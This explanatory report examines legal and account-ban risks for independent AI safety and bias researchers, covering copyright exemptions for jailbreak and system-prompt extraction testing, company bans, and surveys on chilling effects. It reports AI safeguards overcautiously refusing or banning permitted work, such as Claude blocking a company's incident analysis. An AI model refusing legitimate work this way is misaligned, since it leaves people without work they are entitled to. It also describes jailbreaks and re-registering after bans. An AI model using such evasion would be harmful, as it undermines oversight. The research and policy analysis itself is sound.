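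She objected that section 1201 wasn't the cause of the researchers' difficulties. She narrowed the proposal to hosted generative AI, or "software as a service" (SaaS), because almost all the supporters' evidence was about that. She then found that the difficulties came from "third-party control of SaaS platforms". Companies would have that control without section 1201, and an exemption wouldn't stop them from using it. She quoted a paper from the researchers' own evidence, in which Longpre and colleagues acknowledged that legal protection wouldn't prevent suspensions.

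The Register also doubted that the researchers were circumventing anything. Under section 1201, a lock must require information, a process or a treatment, applied with the copyright owner's authority, before it gives access to a work. A password meets this test. She reviewed the methods that supporters had described and found that section 1201 probably covered none of them.

| Conduct | The Register's reasoning |
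|---|---|
| Opening a new account after a ban, or using a valid account in breach of the terms | The user enters genuine credentials, so the login system works as intended |
| Spacing out requests to avoid hitting a rate limit | This is closer to obeying the limit than evading it |
| Changing internet addresses to avoid a rate limit | The limit requires users to hold back, not to supply a key; the evidence on this method was thin |
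| Sending jailbreak prompts | Countless ordinary prompts get through without any key, and nothing showed that the system processes a jailbreak differently |
| Training a model further in a way that weakens its safeguards | Safety training is unlikely to count as a lock, and harmless further training can weaken it by accident |

The Register added that finding new accounts and broken terms outside section 1201 did not mean she approved of them. Hacking into a login system could still violate the law. She thought one automated form of jailbreak came closest to traditional circumvention, but doubted that it would qualify.

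NTIA agreed with the Register of Copyrights about accounts and rate limits but disagreed about some jailbreaks. It thought that a prompt designed to extract a model's hidden instructions would circumvent a digital lock, because the developer had trained the model not to reveal them. NTIA also gave more weight to academics' statements that they feared liability, while the Register wanted specific examples of research that section 1201 had stopped.

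NTIA's fallback proposal was particularly important for bias researchers. NTIA asked the Register, if she wouldn't recommend a new exemption, to interpret the existing one for security research as covering at least some work on trustworthiness, so that biased or discriminatory output could be a "security flaw or vulnerability". She declined, partly because nobody had asked for an expansion through the proper procedure. The security exemption also requires a lawfully acquired device or the permission of the system's owner, so the broader reading would have done little for people testing a hosted model without permission. She had strong reservations about removing that requirement, because researchers would be using other people's servers and a large volume of requests could impose real costs on the companies that run them.

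The researchers didn't get the exemption, but the office that advises on section 1201 issued a written opinion supporting most of their methods. The opinion cites several trial courts that had already refused to treat the misuse of valid credentials as circumvention. Perlmutter worried that granting the exemption would do harm by implying that tests outside it were illegal when they probably weren't. Study B looks fairly safe under her reading because the researchers send ordinary text through valid accounts. Study A looks safer still because it doesn't try to get past any safeguard.

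But her opinion doesn't bind judges, and she considered much of the evidence before her thin. The opinion also gives no protection under other laws. The clearest example is opening a new account after a ban, which she thought fell outside section 1201 but which breaks Anthropic's terms and, after *Power Ventures*, could count as unauthorized access under the CFAA.

Companies still try to use section 1201 against unwanted automated access. Google sued under it over SerpApi, a company that collects Google's search results and sells access to them. A judge dismissed the suit but allowed Google to file it again, according to a July 2026 post in Techdirt's *dmca 1201* archive. The case is about commercial scraping of search results, so it's only loosely comparable to an audit of a chatbot.

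### The 2027 cycle

The U.S. Copyright Office has begun its next round of exemptions. Petitions were due on August 24, 2026, and on October 28 the Office grouped the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes. The Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) doesn't list the subjects of those classes, so it doesn't show whether any of them covers AI research. Supporters have until December 7 to submit evidence, opponents have until February 22, 2027, and supporters can reply until March 22.

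The Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which opponents have challenged. The exemption for security research should therefore last until October 2030, though the same doubt remains about whether it covers bias. A new AI petition would need better evidence than the last one. In 2024 the Register invited researchers to return if they could show that section 1201 was affecting their work, but her finding that the section mostly doesn't apply makes that harder to show. She also suggested that Congress might want to act.

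### Britain and the European Union

British law offers researchers less explicit protection from prosecution. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to access a program or data knowing that the access is unauthorized. As passed, the Act had no defense for research. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering a defense for security researchers. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing means it hasn't consented to Study B. The researchers could answer that the company gave them an account and let them ask questions. Study A would be an odd case to prosecute, but a defense written only for security research might well not cover it.

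EU law is more reassuring about terms of service. A 2013 directive requires member states to criminalize intentional, unauthorized access that bypasses a security measure, at least in cases that aren't minor. According to its preamble, breaching terms of service shouldn't by itself be grounds for criminal proceedings. That favors both studies, although national courts can still be strict with people who report security holes. In January 2024 a German court fined a programmer €3,000 for accessing a company's database with a password he had found in its software, even though he helped expose the flaw.

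The EU also gives lawful users of a copy of a computer program the right to observe, study and test how it works, and contract terms can't take that right away. Britain has kept the same rule. The right could help someone who runs a model on her own machine, if a court accepted that a file of model weights is a program. A user of a hosted chatbot has no copy of it, so the researchers in studies A and B probably couldn't rely on the right against the company's terms.

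## Account bans, legal letters and lawsuits

An AI company can usually stop a test without going to court by closing the tester's account. It generally uses software to find accounts that look suspicious.

### How enforcement works

Enforcement generally starts with a classifier, a program trained to sort text into categories such as self-harm, weapons or hacking. The classifier scores a request or an answer, and the company sets the score at which it acts. A lower cutoff catches more abuse but also flags more people who have done nothing wrong.

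A company's mildest response is to refuse a request or stop a task halfway. If the problem continues, it may send a warning, limit how much the user can do (throttling), suspend the account, or ban the user permanently. For Study A, the résumé comparison, throttling might only slow the work. But if the company also switched the researcher to a weaker model without telling her, she would be auditing the wrong model.

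When abuse is rare, even an accurate classifier flags mostly innocent people. Suppose a company has 10 million accounts, and 1,000 of them belong to people who want help with crimes. Its classifier flags 95 percent of those accounts and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others. It would then flag 950 accounts correctly and about 10,000 by mistake. Employees could check them all by hand, but that would take a lot of reading, and a company worried about a serious attack may prefer to suspend the accounts before hearing any complaints.

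A more accurate classifier wouldn't help Study B, the test of refusals in a little-studied language, because the study's requests really are dangerous and an accurate classifier would still label them that way. The researchers could explain their purpose in each request, but a criminal could type the same explanation. Someone at the company has to review better evidence from outside the chat, such as a university position or an ethics board's approval.

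An appeal lets the user present that evidence. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues compared seven developers and found signs of an appeals process at only three: OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for how they enforced their rules. At the time, a suspended researcher could not know whether a company would restore an account on the grounds that the work was in the public interest. Some of this may have changed since.

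### People banned or warned for testing AI

By March 2024, Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't judge whether the companies had good reasons. They said that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax and that Midjourney suspended researchers the most.

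The best-documented case involves Reid Southen, a visual artist who has worked on films including *The Matrix Resurrections*. In late 2023 he found that Midjourney's image generator produced near copies of shots from well-known movies. He published some of them, and Midjourney revoked his access and wiped his history the same day, according to a newsletter post by Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry who then joined the project.

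Southen opened another account, reported more results and lost that account too. In January 2024, Marcus and Southen published *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. They describe finding hundreds of recognizable characters within two weeks, some from prompts that named no film or character. Midjourney closed at least three of Southen's accounts and kept his subscription fees. Longpre and colleagues put the cost of such suspensions in the hundreds of dollars. They also mention blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses, which make it harder to open a new account.

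Marcus and Southen concluded that Midjourney was apparently trying to suppress their findings. Midjourney closed two of Southen's accounts after he had reported results from them, the first within a day. That timing is hard to explain as coincidence, although software that looks for people making infringing images would also have flagged him. Just before Christmas, the company also added a clause to its terms that threatened legal action or a permanent ban for anyone who used the service "to try to violate the intellectual property rights of others". Read literally, the clause could cover testing whether the model copies.

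The bans made the study more expensive but didn't stop it, because Southen kept opening new accounts. Doing that is legally risky for a researcher in the United States after *Power Ventures*, and a more cautious person would probably have given up after the first ban.

OpenAI emailed warnings to some users in September 2024, after it released o1-preview. This model, code-named Strawberry, reasoned at length before answering, but OpenAI didn't show users the raw reasoning. Landymore, in *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning*, reported that the company was threatening people who tried to get the model to reveal it. The email told them to "halt this activity", PC Gamer reported, and said they could lose access to the model for further violations.

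One recipient was Marco Figueroa, who ran bug bounties for generative AI at Mozilla. 80 Level quotes him as saying that jailbreaks he had attempted for research had put him "on the get banned list". Another user received a warning after merely including the words "reasoning trace" in a prompt. The same filter, rather than his jailbreaks, might have flagged Figueroa, but the email's general wording made it hard to tell.

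According to eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Has Threatened to Ban Users* (2024), OpenAI hid the reasoning because it wanted to keep the raw text for its own monitoring, and it also cited user experience and competitive advantage. A rival could learn a lot from that text, so OpenAI had some reason to guard it, but that doesn't explain why it would threaten someone for mentioning it. Figueroa reported only a warning, and it isn't clear how much he changed his work in response.

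The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, citing examples of OpenAI's software reproducing Times articles nearly word for word. In early 2024 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the lawsuit and called the newspaper's tests of its models "hacking", according to ETCentric's *Researchers Call for Safe Harbor for the Evaluation of AI Tools*. The newspaper's lead lawyer replied that it was "simply using OpenAI's products to look for evidence" of copying.

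OpenAI made the accusation in its defense and didn't sue the newspaper over the tests. The Times already had lawyers and a strong reason to continue, so the accusation probably had little effect on its work. The copyright case was still pending in November 2026. Other developers have tried to discourage this kind of evidence gathering through their terms. Longpre and colleagues cite the license for Meta's downloadable Llama 2 model, which ended a user's right to the model if its outputs became part of intellectual property litigation.

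### The Codex bans of October and November 2026

In fall 2026 OpenAI banned several people who were using its AI to study other products, rather than testing the AI itself. Many of them used a tool called Reverse Engineer Anything, which has an AI agent extract and read the software inside a device. Koebler (2026), in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, describes owners who used such tools to put new operating systems on smart TVs and revive gadgets their manufacturers had abandoned. The agent was often OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code.

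VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) dates the first reports of bans to October 12, when a user said that OpenAI had closed a four-year-old account after an attempt to use the tool with Codex.

In the most prominent case, OpenAI banned a security researcher known online as log4j, who had taken apart the software of his own 2025 Samsung television. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026) that OpenAI banned him for "Cyber Abuse" on October 23, two days after he published the work. He lost access to about $500 in his account. He said he had used OpenAI's service only to study his own device locally, and never to find or exploit vulnerabilities.

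Three days later Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, wrote on X that the blocks were "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries". He said OpenAI didn't prohibit reverse engineering with Codex and was fixing the problem. Eleven days after the ban, on November 3, OpenAI restored log4j's account and emailed an apology for having "incorrectly deactivated" it, without mentioning reverse engineering or any change of policy.

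The apology suggests that OpenAI will correct a mistake once someone there looks at it. But ordinary users may have a harder time getting anyone's attention than log4j, who was well known and whose complaint had spread widely. When VPNLab.io reported on the bans on November 10, OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many accounts it had closed or whether the other users would get theirs back. The problem continued after Gogineni's post. On November 2, a developer reported a "Cyber Abuse" warning from Codex after a security review of the developer's own code.

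An 11-day suspension would hurt some studies more than others. The Study A researcher could send her remaining résumés after the suspension ended. But if the company had updated the model in the meantime, the two halves of her audit would cover different models, and she would have to start over.

Claude Code users reported refusals rather than bans. Some refusals were deliberate, since Anthropic has confirmed that it doesn't allow people to clone games with Claude Code, but others seem to come from safeguards failing to recognize a user's purpose. According to 凤凰网, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, tried using Claude to investigate an attack on its own systems, but Claude's safeguards mistook the analysis for an attack and blocked much of it. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight Chinese model on its own machines and used it to reconstruct a timeline of about 17,000 of the attacker's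 actions.

Other researchers are making the same switch. According to VPNLab.io, Matt Brown, who tests device security for a living, is getting his own machines for running models. He complained that the big labs can change what a model will do for him at any time, without telling him. Running his own models works for taking apart a gas monitor, as Brown did, but researchers testing Claude or ChatGPT need access to those systems. The big labs' systems have mistaken a man studying his television for a hacker, so the researchers in Study B have good reason to worry that these systems will misjudge their work too.

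### Safety and bias researchers since 2025

No well-documented public case from 2025 or 2026 appears to show an AI developer suspending or threatening a researcher for testing a model's safety or bias. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* is about suspected weapons work, not tests of Claude.

The lack of cases might mean that companies have become more tolerant. It could also mean that researchers are avoiding risky tests or keeping quiet about their suspensions, as those in the anonymous cases before March 2024 did. A researcher who hopes to get her account back has little to gain from fighting the company publicly unless private appeals have failed.

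Evidence on bias research is especially limited, as none of the publicly described AI cases began with a bias audit. One likely reason is that audits like Study A break fewer rules and look more like ordinary traffic than safeguard tests do. But an auditor whose account was suspended for sending too many similar requests might never learn that the audit was the cause.

In 2025, during its litigation with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits, including Encode and the Midas Project, that had criticized its plans to restructure or campaigned on AI policy. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind the groups. It did not subpoena them for testing its models. A subpoena doesn't accuse its recipient of breaking the law, but a small organization may need a lawyer to answer one.

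### Earlier cases on social media

Facebook's dispute with New York University (NYU) began with a legal letter and ended with account bans. Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy ran the university's Ad Observatory, which studied political advertising. Thousands of volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the ads Facebook showed them and Facebook's explanation for showing each one. In October 2020, shortly before the US presidential election, Facebook wrote to the researchers demanding that they shut down the extension and delete the data, but they refused.

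In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, saying the extension collected information about people who hadn't consented. It cited its 2019 privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The researchers answered that these people were advertisers, whose names Facebook already published. An FTC official then wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. The letter undercut Facebook's legal excuse, although a company with its record on privacy had some reason to be careful about letting outsiders collect data.

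Facebook never sued. The extension could keep running because it worked in the volunteers' own browsers, but the researchers lost access to Facebook's public archive of political ads and to CrowdTangle, a Facebook tool for tracking how posts spread. Losing access harmed more than one project. Edelson later told Congress that her team had used it to check whether the archive was complete.

AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit in Berlin, gave up its project after a milder threat. The project tested whether Instagram's ranking system favored some kinds of pictures, which made it closer to a bias audit. About 1,500 volunteers installed a browser add-on that recorded what appeared in their feeds. In 2020 AlgorithmWatch reported that the system seemed to favor photographs showing bare skin. Facebook, which owns Instagram, disputed the findings.

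In May 2021 Facebook told AlgorithmWatch at a meeting that the project broke Instagram's terms and European privacy law. According to AlgorithmWatch, the company said it would move to "more formal engagement" if they couldn't resolve the matter. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat to sue, but Facebook denied making one. Because of the possible lawsuit, the nonprofit ended the project that July and deleted its data, so other researchers couldn't reanalyze it.

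In July 2023, X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that had published reports blaming X for an increase in hate speech and misinformation on its platform. X accused CCDH of scraping posts and using another organization's login to get data. Its claims included breach of contract and violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, as the digital rights group EFF explains. X blamed CCDH for "tens of millions of dollars" in lost advertising, according to YubaNet.

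Judge Charles Breyer of the United States District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed every claim in *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate Ltd* in March 2024. He relied partly on a California law that lets courts quickly throw out lawsuits aimed at speech on public issues. "This case is about punishing the defendants for their speech," he wrote, as quoted in MediaPost's *Hate Speech Researchers Fight Musk Bid To Revive Suit*. The contract claim had much the same problem as Food Lion's case against ABC, because X wanted compensation for what advertisers did after reading the reports.

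X appealed and argued that its case was about data security, not speech. The appeals judges seemed unconvinced at the 2026 hearing, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. One questioned the contract damages, and another doubted that the nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information. No ruling had been reported by early December.

CCDH kept publishing reports about X during the case, but it has spent more than three years defending itself against claims that Judge Breyer rejected within eight months. EFF argues that companies bring such suits to burden critics with expense and stress, even if the suits fail. Breyer's ruling supports that view of X's motives, though an appeals court could still disagree.

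### Why bans are more common than lawsuits

X is the only company in these cases that sued people who had studied it. No AI developer is publicly known to have sued anyone for testing its model. Suspensions are more common, but nobody has published a count of the researchers affected, and the published cases are probably a small share of the total.

This is partly because banning a user is easier and less risky for a company than suing. A company can close an account in seconds. The user may lose a few hundred dollars and days or weeks of work, as Southen and log4j did, but that is rarely enough to justify hiring a lawyer. A lawsuit means the company must pay legal fees too, and it puts the company's conduct before a judge and draws attention to the findings it dislikes. But a lawsuit is much worse than a ban for the researcher, because a claim for millions could bankrupt a small organization.

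A company can make a legal threat almost as easily as it can ban an account, and the threat's effect depends heavily on who receives it. NYU's researchers, who had the support of a large university, rejected Facebook's demand, while AlgorithmWatch, which had a small nonprofit's budget, stopped its research after one meeting.

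## What a chilling effect is, and the evidence for one

AlgorithmWatch ended its Instagram project because it feared that Facebook would sue, though Facebook never did. This is an example of a chilling effect, in which people refrain from permitted or valuable conduct because they fear a penalty or can't tell whether one applies. Longpre and colleagues define the term similarly for AI research, and blame unclear norms about testing and a lack of legal and technical protection.

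The definition includes valuable conduct as well as permitted conduct because many companies' terms forbid safeguard tests. If the researchers in Study B, the test of refusals in a little-studied language, cancel it to avoid breaking OpenAI's rules, the public still loses a useful result. A criminal who doesn't ask a chatbot for help because he fears losing his account is also deterred, but this isn't a chilling effect because what he gave up was neither permitted nor valuable.

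### Fear and other obstacles

A researcher may abandon a study for several reasons at once. Fear or doubt about being punished was decisive if she would have gone ahead had she known for certain that nobody would punish her, with everything else unchanged.

A chilling effect deters researchers from work they could still do, so a ban that directly prevents the work doesn't count as one. When Facebook disabled the NYU researchers' accounts, they lost access to its archive of political ads whether or not they were afraid. But if a researcher elsewhere read about the ban and cancelled her own project, that would be a chilling effect, and probably nobody would hear about it.

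Technical blocks and lack of money also stop researchers who aren't afraid. A cap on requests limits everyone who reaches it, and a researcher who can't pay for the API can't use it even with the company's permission.

An agreed delay in publishing is not in itself a chilling effect. A tester who finds a flaw may tell the company and wait a few months before publishing so that the company can fix it first. She has chosen to wait and knows roughly when the wait will end. If she still hasn't published years later because she is afraid of the company, the delay has become a chilling effect.

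### Hard cases

Suppose a developer turns down a researcher's application for free credits. If she can't afford the study without them, lack of money stops her. But Study A, the résumé comparison, costs about $10 in input, which she could easily pay herself. If she drops it because she thinks the rejection means the company disapproves and might close her account, fear stops her. Fear also stops someone who never applies because she doesn't want to draw attention to her plans.

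Suppose a student plans to test a chatbot's instructions for making a toxin by following them in a university laboratory. She reads the usage policy, worries about the consequences and gives up. The policy has probably done some good, since the experiment could have killed someone. But if she also abandons a harmless plan to count how often the chatbot refuses such requests, the loss of that second study is a chilling effect. People will disagree about which studies are too dangerous, and a company may call a test dangerous when most researchers consider it routine. Any count of chilled studies therefore depends partly on who decides which ones were worth doing.

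If a researcher switches to a downloadable model to avoid a ban, her original question about a hosted chatbot remains unanswered. This loss is easy to miss because she still publishes a paper.

Some researchers fear the government rather than the AI company. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research (2026), a membership group for people who study technology, has sued the US government over an immigration policy. It argues that noncitizens now fear detention or deportation for work that helps people use social media and AI safely. If they stop that work out of fear, the policy has had a chilling effect that better terms of service from AI companies wouldn't reverse.

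### A simple decision rule

A researcher who thinks about the risks in purely financial terms will go ahead with a study if

private value > P(ban) × cost of ban + P(suit) × cost of suit + cost of legal advice

where P(ban) and P(suit) are her estimates of the chance of a ban and of a lawsuit. The private value is what the study is worth to her, for example as a publication that helps her find a job.

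Take a student who wants to run a study like Study B, with invented numbers throughout. She thinks there is a 20 percent chance of a ban, which would cost her $20,000 because her other research depends on the same account. She puts the chance of a lawsuit at 0.2 percent and its cost at $500,000. A lawyer would charge her $5,000 for advice. Her expected cost is

0.2 × $20,000 + 0.002 × $500,000 + $5,000 = $10,000

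The study is worth $8,000 to her, so she drops it. The public would have gained $200,000 from the results, but almost none of that would have gone to her. A company partner with permission faces none of these costs and would run the same study even if it were worth only $500 to him.

The lawsuit is the most frightening risk, but it adds only $1,000 to her total, compared with $4,000 for the possible ban and $5,000 for the lawyer. Even with no chance of a suit, she would still face $9,000 in costs and would stop, unless she felt safe enough to do without the lawyer.

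She also knows less about the chance of a lawsuit than about any of the other numbers. The table shows how her total changes if she adjusts only that estimate, and what a second researcher, who values the same study at $12,000, would decide.

| Estimated chance of a suit | Expected cost of a suit | Total expected cost | Student ($8,000) | Second researcher ($12,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 (1 in 10,000) | $50 | $9,050 | Stops | Goes ahead |
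| 0.002 (1 in 500) | $1,000 | $10,000 | Stops | Goes ahead |
| 0.02 (1 in 50) | $10,000 | $19,000 | Stops | Stops |

Suppose the second researcher can't tell whether the chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 50, and considers them equally likely. The average is about 1 in 100, which makes her total roughly $14,000, so she gives up the study. If the true chance was 1 in 10,000, she would have run it had she known. The public then loses a study because the company's terms were vague, even if the company never intended to sue anyone.

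The rule probably understates how much the risk of a lawsuit worries a student. Most people would pay well over $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-500 chance of losing $500,000, for the same reason that they insure their houses. But the rule applies only to researchers who read the terms and think about them. Someone who clicks "accept" and starts testing without doing so isn't deterred, although she may get into trouble later.

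Bias audits should fare better under the rule. If Study A carried a 2 percent chance of the same $20,000 ban and a 1-in-5,000 chance of the same lawsuit, its expected cost would be $500 without a lawyer. Few researchers who cared about the results would drop the study over that. A researcher would be less sure if she wanted to test a consumer app by script or sort photographs by race, because the terms are less permissive about both.

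### What researchers have reported

Longpre and colleagues based their account on informal discussions among themselves and with others who test AI models. They report that many researchers wait for someone else to go first and then copy what that person did. In terms of the decision rule, these researchers are using other people's experience to estimate their own chance of a ban. They also describe people choosing milder subjects than they otherwise might, such as text rather than more provocative images. Some share their findings only with close contacts because they don't know what they may publish.

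These are plausible reactions, but the paper doesn't give the number of people who described each one. Its authors acknowledge that they heard only from people who had chosen to do safety research, not from those whom legal uncertainty had scared away. That could make the problem look smaller than it is. But the authors were campaigning for legal protection, and colleagues who shared their worries may have been more willing to talk to them.

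Shayne Longpre gave more specific testimony at the April 2024 hearing on the request for a copyright exemption, transcribed in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing* (2024). He said that he and colleagues in his laboratory at MIT had considered testing OpenAI's systems for trustworthiness. They read the terms and emailed the company, but it never replied, and they had "lingering concerns" about legal liability. They also worried about what would happen if OpenAI suspended their account and they opened another.

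Longpre didn't say whether they had dropped the project. Steven Englund, a lawyer for the copyright owners, understood him to mean that they had. Englund blamed the terms of service rather than section 1201, which he couldn't find mentioned in the researchers' open letter. This distinction mattered for the exemption, but it doesn't count against a chilling effect, because fear of a contract claim may stop a researcher as readily as fear of a copyright claim.

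Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, the bug bounty company, said testers hired to look for bias in a customer's product might discover that the flaw lies in another company's underlying model. She said there had been some concern about whether to report such findings, since the testers had permission from the customer but not from the model's developer. She didn't give an example of a flaw that had gone unreported.

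The clearest written admission is in a 2024 conference paper on jailbreaks by Deng, Liu, Li and others, who wrote that they had "only conducted a small experiment" because of rate limits and the risk of suspension. Supporters of the exemption quoted it in the Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers' *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024), a memo on a meeting with the Copyright Office. Rate limits are a technical restriction that would have applied even if the researchers had not feared suspension, so it's hard to know how large the experiment would have been without that fear. The statement is still better evidence than a general complaint, because the researchers had no obvious reason to exaggerate in a technical note about their method.

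The same memo cites the open letter's more than 350 signatures as proof of a broad chilling effect. The letter states that independent researchers fear legal risks, and the signatures show that many people in the field took the problem seriously. But a person could sign out of sympathy without having changed any plans. Longpre and colleagues left the letter open for signatures rather than polling a fixed group, so nobody can say what share of researchers agreed with it.

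Testimony about bias research is weaker. The main example at the hearing was a hypothetical researcher who loses her account while studying discrimination, and a lawyer for the DVD organization objected to the use of a hypothetical. The *Sandvig* plaintiffs are more convincing because they went to court over their fear of being prosecuted for testing hiring sites, but they weren't testing a chatbot.

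### Would asking permission help?

Morgan Reed, president of the app developers' association ACT, sympathized with Longpre but thought he could have solved his problem with a phone call or an email to the right person. Longpre replied that this couldn't work for thousands of researchers, because an AI company might have only one or two people answering such requests.

Computer scientists at the University of California, San Diego, had already tried something similar with consumer products. In *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues, 2017), four established security researchers asked 75 companies for permission to test one product from each. The team excluded companies that may never have received the request and those that wouldn't continue by email. The remaining companies granted 13 of 33 requests from academics,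 but only 2 of 20 from researchers with no university affiliation. Most of the other requests got no answer.

Of the 15 companies that gave permission, four wanted editorial control over the published report and two required a nondisclosure agreement. One approval took eight months, a long wait for a student. The researchers had refused phone calls to keep the exchanges comparable, so someone willing to talk might have done better.

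The fear of companies that the team was trying to measure also made it harder to find people to send the requests. Three willing researchers withdrew, two of them because they feared retaliation from companies they dealt with regularly, some of which funded their projects.

### What surveys have found

The most useful surveys are of security and social media researchers, so their numbers may not apply to AI researchers. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues also ran the survey with the most carefully designed questions. They invited 1,369 people from mailing lists about security flaws and got 110 usable responses. Respondents rated their agreement with five statements about why they had decided against studying a particular target. One reason was concern about legal challenges, and the other four were more mundane, such as not having enough computing power. Including these four made it less obvious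 to respondents which reason the team was interested in.

More than 38 percent of respondents agreed or strongly agreed that legal concerns had led them to skip a target. Respondents were 1.5 times as likely to agree strongly with this statement as with the others, a statistically significant difference. About 49 percent had feared legal action at some point. Of those, 53 percent, or roughly a quarter of the whole sample, said the fear had stopped or changed a project. In written comments, one person reported that they had "sat on a vuln for a decade", and another reported destroying their notes.

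Only about one in 12 people invited completed the survey, and people who had been through a legal dispute may have been more likely to respond. If none of the others had ever skipped a target, about 3 percent of everyone invited would have done so. The true share is probably much higher, but the survey can't show how much. The questions also covered whole careers, so a respondent who had skipped one target in 20 years counted the same as someone who did so every month.

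Fear was much more common than legal action. While 22 percent had received a legal threat, only two of the 110 respondents had been sued over their research. Some defied the threats, and one did "the exact opposite" of what the company wanted.

A newer survey, *Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It covered 90 security researchers and 22 journalists who cover security, recruited through websites and social media. About half had received a legal threat, and 63 percent of those didn't retract or change their work. But 44 percent of all respondents, including some who had never received a threat, said that fear of threats had affected their research or reporting.

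These results are compatible. Somebody who receives a legal threat has usually done the research already and may have an employer's lawyer to call, so she has good reasons to refuse to back down. She loses much less by giving up a project she hasn't started. The 44 percent figure is only a rough measure of fear of companies, however, because the question also covered threats from criminals, some of them violent. In some cases, the researcher's employer made the decision to retract, to avoid the risk of a lawsuit.

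The best-known survey of platform researchers shows how easily people can confuse fear with lack of money. In September 2023, at Reuters' request, the technology researchers' coalition surveyed 167 people who studied social media. They reported 30 cancelled projects about X, 47 stalled ones and 27 that had moved to other platforms, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk's X restructuring curtails disinformation research, spurs legal fears*. X had recently sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, and 104 respondents said they were concerned about possible legal action.

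But most respondents blamed the cancellations and pauses on changes to X's API. X had ended free academic access, which had given researchers about 10 million tweets a month, and now charged from $100 to $42,000 a month, with less data at the lower prices. Columbia Journalism Review's *What happened to academic research on Twitter?* (2023) also attributed the disruption to the new charges. Tech Policy Press' *The Future of Platform Research Depends on Collective Action* later said the same survey found that most of the researchers cited fear of being sued. Most did worry about being sued, but that was not why most of them stopped. Some were affected by both the API changes and the legal risk. One researcher, who was studying how people on X discuss rape, moved the project to another platform because of legal risk and because the data available without the API might not be scientifically sound.

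Lack of money appears to be the larger obstacle in the wider field too. In 2025 the coalition published a report drawing on nearly 500 technology researchers in 45 countries. According to CAAD's *Independent tech researchers are under pressure* (2025), the report found that 85 percent named lack of resources as their biggest challenge and 60 percent struggled to get data. A promise not to sue or ban researchers wouldn't give them funding, though it might save them legal fees.

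### The evidence on the other side

The strongest reason to doubt a severe chilling effect is that researchers publish so many safeguard tests. Longpre and colleagues cite about 20 studies by outsiders from 2023 and early 2024, several by the paper's own coauthors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites six works on jailbreaking in a single sentence. Amit Elazari, who supported the copyright exemption, told the Copyright Office that there were "thousands of papers" on auditing AI and other algorithms. Her figure was off the cuff and covers much more than tests of hosted chatbots, but research in the field clearly hasn't stopped.

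Lawsuits are also rare, and no AI developer has publicly sued anyone for testing its model. This could partly be because researchers avoid the tests most likely to provoke a lawsuit. But people have published many jailbreaks without being taken to court, including jailbreaks of products whose terms forbade them. A researcher planning an ordinary jailbreak test therefore has good reason to put the chance of a suit near the lowest estimate in the table. She has more reason to worry about a ban, since companies have suspended researchers before.

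Published work may also reassure later researchers. If they wait for someone else to go first, each test that goes unpunished should make the next one look safer. This might have weakened the chilling effect since 2024 for common kinds of jailbreak research, though it would do little to reassure researchers considering a type of test that nobody has tried.

### Looking for studies that don't exist

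We can't tell from the number of published papers how many more there would be if researchers didn't fear penalties. Suppose researchers publish 1,000 tests in a year. Without that fear, they might have published 1,050 or 3,000, and the 1,000 papers would look much the same in either case. Interest in AI has grown so quickly that the number of tests could rise every year even if fear held back a large share of them.

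By 2024, Longpre and colleagues had noticed that most independent testing involved either OpenAI's models or Meta's downloadable Llama models. Researchers liked Llama partly because they could test it on their own machines without risking an account, which suggests that some were avoiding bans. But they also had other reasons to choose these models. They could download Llama for free and examine its internals, and OpenAI's models had a convenient API and a huge number of users.

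A better approach is to ask people directly about work they avoided. Ithaka S+R's *Monitoring State and Federal Policy Impacts on Research Practices* surveyed 4,003 US researchers about the effects of state laws on "divisive concepts" and diversity programs. Overall, 20 percent had avoided some topics because of state laws, compared with 29 percent in states with such laws. A survey of AI researchers could similarly compare those who wanted to test models with strict terms and those who wanted to test models with lenient ones.

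Such a survey should start from a list of researchers who might plausibly have run a test, such as doctoral students in machine learning and social scientists who study discrimination. Inviting only researchers who have published tests would miss those who decided against running one, and they matter most here. The questions should cover specific projects from the past year, and whether the respondent would have gone ahead with enough money but no permission, or with permission but no extra money.

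Interviews could explain decisions that a questionnaire would miss. They can also uncover research that never reached a journal, but they can't measure how common such decisions are. In *Research on legal risk experiences*, Park sought people who had faced legal risk under US or British law, including those who had only had to think hard about it. Help Net Security's *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities* describes an earlier interview study in which some researchers dealt with the risks by reporting flaws through intermediaries or by not publishing them.

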